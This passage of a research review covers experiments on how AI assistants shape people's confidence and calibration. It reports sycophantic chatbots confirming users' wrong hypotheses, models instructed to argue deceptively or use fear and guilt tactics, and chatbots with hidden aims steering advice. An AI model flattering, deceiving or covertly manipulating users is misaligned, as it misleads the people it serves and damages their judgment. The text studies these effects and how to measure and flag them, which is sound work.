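People can become better calibrated by being more cautious about everything, or by learning which cells call for caution. Only learning this gives them new information. Resolution is one way to check for that information, but it reduces all of a person's judgments to a single number. Hegeman and colleagues therefore also compared the judgments by their Blackwell informativeness, a concept from the statistician David Blackwell. One set of calibrated probabilities is more informative in this sense than another if it leads to decisions at least as good, however serious each kind of error is.

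Two sets of probabilities can have the same resolution without either being more informative in Blackwell's sense. Suppose two doctors each look at 600 cells, half of them blasts. The first doctor correctly gives 100 blasts a probability of 100% and 100 other cells 0%, and says 50% for the remaining 400. The second says 79% for half of the cells and 21% for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a resolution of about 0.083. If treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of a blast is above 25%, the first doctor is more useful, because she can rule out 100 cells, while the second doctor's 21% is only just below the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the second doctor is more useful, because the first doctor's 50% doesn't favor either decision for 400 cells.

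The researchers replaced each reported probability with the frequency predicted by that person's calibration curve for that phase. This correction cancels out a general increase in caution, so someone who used to say 90% and now says 80% for the same kinds of cells has the same corrected probabilities as before. If someone has learned to tell hard cells from easy ones, their corrected probabilities are more spread out but have the same average. Statisticians call this a mean-preserving spread, and it is the condition for being more informative in Blackwell's sense.

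The corrected probabilities were very slightly more spread out in the final test. The change looked about the same in all three groups, including the people who saw no probabilities and so could not have learned from the AI how sure to be about each cell. The conservative group seems to have picked up the AI's general level of caution without learning which cells are hard.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that calibration improved, because the researchers compared the spreads on a graph without a statistical test. The conservative group's resolution rose by 0.006 more than that of the group without probabilities (95% interval −0.003 to 0.014), so the conservative group may have learned a little about individual cells.

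If participants only became more cautious, a sentence of advice might have worked as well as making 100 predictions with the AI. The experiment had no group that was only told people tend to be overconfident, and none that practised without the AI, so it shows that the conservative display worked better than the other two, but not that people needed an AI to improve.

### Why the most faithful display was not the best teacher

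The recalibrated probabilities matched the AI's chance of being right much more closely than the conservative ones (reliability of 0.005 versus 0.036, where lower is better), but they did not improve people's calibration. Hegeman and colleagues call this an alignment problem, because the probability that best describes the AI may not be the one that best helps the learner. The conflict gets worse as AI improves. A perfect AI that was also perfectly calibrated would always give a probability of 0% or 100%, which amounts to giving people the right answer, and earlier studies found that this kind of feedback does not improve calibration.

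Toning down an AI's probabilities to help people learn may make their decisions worse in the meantime. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI when its probabilities were more extreme, because they trusted it more. They argue that the AI's calibrated probability should stay available, and that developers should disclose any version they have toned down for teaching. They do not recommend misleading users about how sure an AI is.

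### People's confidence moves towards the AI's

Seeing an AI's confidence can also make people's calibration worse after the AI is withdrawn. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict from a person's age, job and other details whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 in which they saw an AI's prediction and confidence after giving their own, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People were right about 64% of the time without it.

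While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to 80.4%. After the AI was withdrawn, their confidence moved only part of the way back. Their accuracy did not change. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, and by the last stage the gap between their confidence and the AI's was no longer clearly smaller than at the start. But the shift toward the AI's confidence lasted among participants who got no feedback. Chatbot users often don't get feedback on their own guesses either.

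In the last stage, 194 of the 270 people were overconfident but still less confident than the AI had been. Moving towards the AI's confidence would take these people further from their own accuracy, and Li and colleagues conclude that the shift harmed calibration for most participants. As support, they report that among these 194 people, after adjusting for accuracy, being closer to the AI's confidence correlated strongly with higher calibration error. But arithmetic nearly guarantees this correlation. If two people are equally accurate and both are overconfident, the more confident one will nearly always have the larger error, and if both are below the AI's 80.4% confidence, that person is also closer to the AI. The correlation doesn't show how much anyone's calibration changed between the first stage and the last.

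The cause of the shift is also not certain, because everyone saw the same AI and no group worked without one. Li and colleagues point out that some people whose confidence began above the AI's became less confident, so the AI did not simply make everybody surer. But people with unusually high or low averages tend to move towards the middle when they are measured again. An experiment that showed different groups different levels of AI confidence would distinguish the AI's influence from this tendency, and Hegeman and colleagues did roughly that.

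### Reconciling the two experiments

The results fit together once we consider how confident people were at the start and how confident the AI appeared. Suppose a person's average confidence is c, the AI's is m, and the person moves a fraction k of the way towards the AI. Their average confidence then changes by

k × (m − c).

If people's accuracy stays the same, their overconfidence changes by as much as their confidence does. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and their confidence moves halfway toward the AI's. If they start at 72% and the AI shows 80%, they end at 76%, and their overconfidence grows from 8 points to 12. If they start at 90% and the AI shows 70%, they end at 80%, and their overconfidence shrinks from 26 points to 16.

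Most people who predicted incomes were like the first person, and many who judged cells with the conservative AI were like the second. Li and colleagues had suggested pairing overconfident people with less confident AIs to improve the people's calibration.

The formula predicts that people who saw the recalibrated AI should have become more overconfident, because it was more certain than they were. But their reliability worsened by only 0.005, which could easily be chance. They may have had little room to become surer, since so many of their reports were already extreme. They had also just received feedback on 100 cells, and in the income experiment feedback weakened the influence of the AI's confidence.

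In both experiments the AI was more accurate than the people using it. If such an AI is calibrated, its confidence is higher than theirs should be when they answer without it, so copying its confidence leaves them overconfident. A user who is more accurate than the AI would become underconfident by copying it.

### A month of checking the news with AI

Both of these experiments tested people minutes after the AI was withdrawn. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

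The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average on the items people discussed with it. Unaided accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all the decline came from fake items, which people increasingly took to be real.

Participants in this study rated their confidence from 0 to 100% with each judgment, but Rani and colleagues analysed only whether the judgments were right, so they did not measure calibration. If participants' confidence stayed level while their unaided accuracy fell, they became more overconfident. If their confidence fell too, they may have noticed they were doing worse. The researchers have released the data, so someone could still score the ratings.

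The estimated decline was smaller for the judgments people made at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot. In weeks 2 and 4, these judgments amount to unaided tests two weeks after the last use of the AI. Accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The decline at the end of sessions was 8.5 points larger, which Rani and colleagues suggest came partly from short-term dependence on the AI or from tiredness. But the standard error of that difference is about 6 points if the two declines are treated as independent, so the data do not clearly show that one was steeper.

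Rani and colleagues describe 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who came to say that the AI had taught them to spot false news. They write that this group's performance was actually declining, but they report a decline only for the whole sample. To show that someone's sense of progress is mistaken, researchers have to compare it with that person's own results.

### Groups that practise without AI

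Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group doing the same task without AI. People might have done worse by week 4 because they were bored with the study, or because the later items were harder. Comparison with a group that practised without AI would have accounted for both possibilities and shown how much people learn on their own. Someone whose unaided accuracy rises from 60% to 65% after using an AI has improved, but the AI has still hindered their learning if practice alone would have taken them to 72%.

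Experiments with such groups have mostly measured performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI for the first 12 of 15 fraction problems, then removed it without warning. These people solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI could help weak participants reach that threshold. In a second experiment, they selected people using a test taken before any AI use, and the gap was smaller (71% against 77%).

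People who had lost the AI also skipped more of the last problems in the first experiment (20% against 11%). In the film-question experiments, people with an AI available almost never declined to answer, so people may become more willing to answer when they are given an AI and less willing when it is withdrawn. But people may skip a fraction problem because they don't want to make the effort, rather than because they doubt their answer, and Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence.

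*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarizes a larger experiment by Bastani and colleagues that also found harm. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it.

AI does not always leave people worse off. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed about half of them to use AI. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them had no lasting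 advantage in their unaided essays.

How people use an AI may therefore explain some of the disagreement, though participants chose how to use it. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar pattern in board-game puzzles. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better without it later, and people who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse. This may only be because stronger players are more inclined to explain their thinking.

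Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the real effect, while students without access overestimated it. This is encouraging, but the question was about AI's effect on learning, and someone could answer it correctly while being far too sure of their individual test answers.

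Of these experiments, only the ones on blood cells and incomes compared confidence with accuracy question by question after the AI was withdrawn, and each took place within a single session. If half of the conservative display's advantage over the display without probabilities had faded a month later, a follow-up then would need roughly 310 people per group, instead of 100, to have an 80% chance of detecting what remained. About 27% of participants in the month-long news study dropped out, and at that rate researchers would have to recruit around 430 people per group.

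## Experiments with flattering and persuasive AI

An assistant can make people more confident without giving them real evidence, either by agreeing with what they already think or by arguing persuasively for something false. A proper score should detect both, but in practice it detects some kinds of influence much better than others.

### Why agreement makes people surer

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and praise their ideas. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the examples they see.

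They imagine a person who has seen some data, d₀, and gives each possible hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). The person picks one hypothesis, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the AI. An unbiased AI would ignore h* and reply with an example from the real world. A sycophantic AI replies with an example, d₁, of the kind one would see if h* were true. The person mistakes this for evidence about the real world and updates by Bayes' rule:

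p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀).

The denominator, a sum over all the hypotheses h′, is how likely the person thought they were to see d₁. It is also how often the AI really produces d₁, because the person names each hypothesis as often as they believe it and the AI follows whichever one they name. When we average over all the examples the AI might give, the two cancel, and the average updated belief is

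Σ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀),

where the sum is over the examples. This is what the person believed at the start, so across many users the average belief does not move. But each user keeps getting examples that fit their own hypothesis and grows surer of it, although they chose it before seeing any of them.

The result about the average depends on people naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose someone who is 60% sure that a statement is true always says "true", and the AI's examples then support "true" four times out of five. A supporting example raises their belief to 86% and a contrary one lowers it to 27%, for an average of 74%. Average belief then moves towards what most people already thought.

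### What the extra certainty costs

Suppose many people think a statement is 50% likely to be true. When asked to guess, half say "true" and half say "false". The AI's examples then move those who said "true" to 80% and those who said "false" to 20%. Their average estimate is still 50%. Whether the statement is true or false, half of them now score 0.04 and the other half 0.64, so the average Brier score worsens from 0.25 to 0.34.

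The increase of 0.09 is the variance of the new beliefs, 0.3². This holds generally. For any one statement with outcome y (1 or 0),

average Brier score = (average belief − y)² + variance of beliefs.

If conversations with an AI leave the average belief unchanged but spread people's beliefs further apart, the average score worsens by exactly the increase in variance, whether the statement is true or false. An experimenter can therefore detect this kind of harm before anyone knows the answer. Because people's errors on the same statement point in different directions, adding participants helps much more than it does when the assistant misleads everyone in the same way.

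The same movements could also improve the score. If the examples came from the real world and supported the correct answer 80% of the time, people would again end at 80% or 20%, but 80% of them would favor the correct answer, giving a score of 0.16. The theorem that correctly used information never worsens the expected score applies here. Each person moves 30 points in both cases, so a researcher who measured only how far people moved could not tell the two cases apart.

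Repetition makes the damage worse. If the people in the example guess again based on their new beliefs and get a second example of the same kind, about two-thirds end at 94% or 6% and the rest return to 50%, which gives a score of 0.38. After many rounds, nearly everyone is almost certain, half of them wrongly, and the score approaches 0.50.

### A chatbot that picks examples to fit

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot, GPT-5.1, showed them another sequence.

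The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups. If someone proposed "increases by 2", the confirming version might show 8-10-12, and the disconfirming version might show 2-8-14, which breaks that rule but satisfies the real one. A third version took its sequences from a list of random even numbers. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

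| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their ideas. With a fifth version, which praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, 11.8% found the rule. The confirming and disconfirming versions differed in how many people found the rule, but that difference could be due to chance. Random sequences probably worked best because they conflicted with many wrong rules at once, whereas 2-8-14 still fits "even numbers going up".

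Batista and Griffiths report changes in confidence, from which we can roughly estimate how overconfident people were at the end. Average confidence in the random group fell by 57 points, so it started at 57% or higher and ended at 43% or lower. About 30% of that group found the rule, so the group was overconfident by at most about 14 points. If the default group started equally confident, as random assignment should ensure, its confidence ended at 62% or higher, while 6% found the rule. That group was therefore overconfident by at least 56 points, with a calibration error (the reliability term) of at least 0.3.

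Uneven dropout complicates the comparison. In the random group, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, perhaps because watching one's ideas fail is discouraging. The dropout can't explain the main result. If the missing people had gained as much confidence as the confirming group did, the random group's average would still have fallen by 46 points. If 16% of the random group also gave no final rule, and all of them would have got it wrong, about 25% of the group would have found the rule, still four times the default figure.

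Each rating also applied to the rule a person proposed in that round, and people could change rules between rounds. Much of the fall in the random group's ratings probably came from people who had dropped a rule they were sure of and tried another. To apply the variance result directly, an experimenter would have to ask about the same rules in every round and use many puzzles with different answers.

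The effect may be weaker when people discuss opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, another to be more sycophantic and a third to be less sycophantic, and gave the fourth, the default, no special instructions. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions. It fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the overall test for differences in how often confidence fell was inconclusive after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

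The default version may already have been so sycophantic that extra flattery made no difference. On three sets of test questions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, so a developer who chose between versions by user ratings would reject it.

### Truthful and deceptive persuaders

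Sycophancy pushes different people in different directions, whereas a persuader pushes them towards a chosen answer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 900 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone. Others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could win a bonus for being persuasive. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers knew only that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful".

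| Quiz takers | Accuracy, persuader truthful | Accuracy, persuader deceptive | Confidence, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 78.9% |
| With a human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% | 66.5% |

About half of the questions came with each kind of persuasion, so people with Claude got roughly 69% right overall, almost the same as people working alone, but their confidence was 12 points higher. People alone were underconfident by about 4 points, while people with Claude were overconfident by about 10. Human persuaders also left overall accuracy unchanged and raised confidence by 9 points, so most of the rise in confidence did not require an AI. Some of the rise may have come from spending more time on each question rather than from persuasion, because people with a partner had to spend at least two minutes and people alone could move on after 20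 seconds. A second experiment with a different model, DeepSeek v3, found a similar rise in confidence, from 68.8% to 78.7%.

Schoenegger and colleagues report neither Brier scores nor separate confidence figures for truthful and deceptive persuasion. If everyone had given their group's average confidence to every answer, the Brier score would have been 0.21 for people alone, 0.15 with a truthful Claude and 0.30 with a deceptive one. Across all questions, the score with Claude would have been 0.23, barely worse than working alone. A persuader that mixes truth and lies can therefore do a lot of harm on some questions with little effect on the overall score. An experimenter who knows which answer the persuader argued for can score the two kinds of question separately, but someone testing a commercial assistant from outside usually does not know this.

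The real figures would depend on whether people were less sure when the persuader was lying. Higher confidence did go with higher accuracy, so they had some ability to tell. With experience over the ten questions, they also became less willing to follow a deceptive AI, but they followed a truthful one as much as before.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" partly explain Claude's advantage over human persuaders. But in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, emphatic wording moved people no further than plain wording. The quiz evidence is weaker on this point because it comes from correlations within the chats.

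### Measures of movement towards a target

The quiz experiment mainly measured compliance, or how often people chose the answer the persuader wanted. People complied with a deceptive Claude 46% of the time, but people working alone chose the wrong answer 30% of the time, so the 46% overstates how often Claude changed people's minds. Many studies of manipulation use similar outcomes, which record whether people moved where the persuader wanted rather than whether they moved towards the truth.

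The largest of these experiments is in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. In the UK, the US and India, 10,101 people rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, then rated it again after either chatting with Gemini 3 Pro or reading one-sided information cards. The researchers told the model to argue for one side. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, and in the other they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

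Akbulut and colleagues use two measures of belief change:

- Belief strengthening applies to people who start out neutral or on the model's side. It counts those who end further from 50 on that side.
- Belief flip applies to people who start out on the other side. It counts those who cross 50.

They compare the odds of each outcome after a chat to the odds after reading the cards. On public policy, people were more likely to strengthen their view, and more likely to flip it, after talking to either version of the model than after reading the cards. There was no clear difference between the versions, although manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other. On supplements, people were less likely to strengthen their view after talking to the model without the manipulative instructions than after reading the cards.

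Both measures discard a lot of information. Moving from 60 to 61 counts as strengthening just as much as moving from 60 to 95. Moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip, but moving from 5 to 45 does not. More importantly, neither measure distinguishes a justified change from an unjustified one. The table shows how a movement measure and a Brier score would treat four kinds of influence on people who start at 50%. Half of the statements are true in every row except the third, where all are true.

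| What the AI does | Average movement towards "true" | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with each person's guess, moving them to 80% or 20% | 0 points | 0.34 |
| Argues for every statement, moving everyone to 80% | +30 | 0.34 |
| Argues only for true statements, moving everyone to 80% | +30 | 0.04 |
| Gives evidence that is right 80% of the time, moving people to 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.16 |

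The score distinguishes the persuader that ignores the truth from the one that follows it, which the movement measure can't do. It also detects the sycophantic AI, which doesn't move people towards a common target. But the sycophantic AI and the persuader that ignores the truth get the same score, and only the movement measure shows that the persuader is pushing everybody the same way. An experimenter who wants to know how good people's judgments are and who is steering them needs both measures.

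Movement measures can also cover behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people agreed to sign a petition, donate part of their bonus or stake it on their chosen investment. People could do any of these without changing any of their probability judgments.

### Hidden aims and warnings about them

Two studies from 2026 tested advice from an AI with a hidden aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging people to invest more, even in risky assets. Before and after the chat, people rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a related statement was, and how confident they were in that rating.

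Shen and colleagues checked whether automated tests for manipulation could predict how far people's beliefs moved. They applied nine ratings from earlier work to the conversations. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of the shift, and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a weak one (0.14). Language models that read the conversation and predicted the person's final rating did better. Their predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. But the predictions were still typically off by about 20 points, so researchers still need to ask people what they believe.

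In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against manipulative AI. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half of them used an interface that flagged manipulative replies and let them see the tactic and the aim behind it.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
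| Rise in confidence | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |

The warnings cut the movement by 78% but made no difference to the rise in confidence. Confidence here means how sure people were of their own rating, so someone can be 90% confident that a statement deserves a 30. The result therefore does not show that the warnings failed to protect people from overconfidence. People who saw warnings may have become surer of a view they had examined and kept, while the others became surer of a view the AI had shifted.

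Part of the rise may have happened even without the chat, because the system offered people topics on which their first ratings of belief and confidence were low, and unusually low ratings tend to go up when people give them again. This could account for some or all of the 3.3-point rise in the group with warnings, but it does not explain the difference between the groups because it affects both equally.

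The 78% is also a best case, because the interface based its warnings on the chatbot's record of which tactic it was using. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text, two human judges agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with them.

Scoring could show whether warnings also make people resist good advice, which the movement measure does not show. In the quiz, truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1. Suppose warnings cut both effects by 78%. An AI that is truthful on 90% of questions and deceptive on the rest would then raise accuracy by about 2 points, compared with about 9.5 without warnings. A test would need questions with known answers and both an honest AI and a manipulative one.

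### Questions with no outcome

None of the statements in these two studies has an outcome to score. "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" means different things to different people, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics depends partly on what someone values. If a person goes from 40 to 70 on such a question, an experimenter can't measure whether the new answer is closer to the truth.

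A partial answer is to score the factual beliefs that support the opinion. A researcher could ask people how likely it is that a plastics ban would halve the number of bags found on beaches within two years. If a persuader changed their minds about the ban by misleading them about its effects, their scores on such questions would get worse. But researchers can score many of these predictions only if the government adopts the policy, and the approach does not detect persuasion that works by changing how much people care about litter compared with cost.

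*DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, offers a different standard for contested political questions. It compares the effect of an AI on people's opinions with the results of deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers ask a sample of the public for their opinions, give them balanced briefing materials and time to discuss the issues in moderated groups, then ask again. The change in opinion suggests what people would think if they were better informed. According to Shen and colleagues, *DeliberationBench* found that language models tend to move opinions in the same direction as deliberation does.

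This is reassuring about the average direction of influence, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinion is correct. But the standard is only as good as the briefing materials and discussions, and it exists only for issues that somebody has polled this way. An AI could also pass by frightening people into the opinion that deliberation would have led them to. Because the comparison uses average changes, it could miss a sycophantic AI that makes people on both sides more extreme. In an experiment by Rathje and colleagues that Batista and Griffiths cite, short conversations with sycophantic AI did make people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

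### Evidence that is true but selective

A persuader can improve people's scores while misleading them about what matters. Suppose an investor gives 50% to each of ten true statements about a fund, five favourable and five unfavourable. The seller's assistant explains the favourable ones, and the investor moves to 90% on those and stays at 50% on the others. The investor's average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.13, but the investor has a more favourable view of the fund than someone who knew all ten facts would have.

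Experimenters can reveal the selection by scoring the favourable and unfavourable statements separately, since scores improve by 0.24 on the favourable ones and not at all on the unfavourable ones. They can also ask a question that depends on both kinds of fact, such as whether the fund will beat the market over the next year. The number puzzle used a question of this kind. The confirming chatbot showed people nothing false, because all its sequences satisfied the real rule, but the question about the rule depended on sequences it never showed them.

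Questions chosen by the assistant's developer are unlikely to cover what the assistant leaves out. An outside tester has to think of the omitted facts, which is hard in an unfamiliar subject. Comparing the assistant's users with people who get a balanced briefing helps, because the briefed group's scores show what the users could have learned.

### Why a worse score does not prove manipulation

An honest assistant with mistaken beliefs can worsen people's scores as much as a dishonest one. A sound assistant can too if people trust it too much, like the adviser who is right 60% of the time but whom people treat as right 95% of the time. The default chatbot in the number puzzle made people more confident in wrong rules even though no one had told it to.

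The cause of users' errors may not matter much to someone deciding whether an assistant is safe to use, since the users are equally misinformed either way. Researchers can identify the cause by varying it. In the quiz, the persuader was randomly assigned an answer to argue for, so the difference of 27 points between truthful and deceptive persuasion must come from that instruction. A tester who can't control the assistant's instructions can look at the direction of people's errors. If a test has equal numbers of statements that would help and hurt a company if people believed them, honest mistakes should favour and hurt the company about equally often. If people's beliefs shifted in the company's favour on 45 of the 60 statements where their scores got worse, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. This would be evidence of a bias, which could come from one-sided training data or a deliberate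 instruction.

A better score does not prove that nothing is wrong. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish "outcome harm", the damage that a changed belief or action does to a person, from "process harm", the wrong of bypassing someone's ability to reason even if they come to no other harm. A chatbot that invents a frightening story to convince a smoker that smoking causes cancer improves the smoker's Brier score, so someone has to read the conversation to find the process harm.
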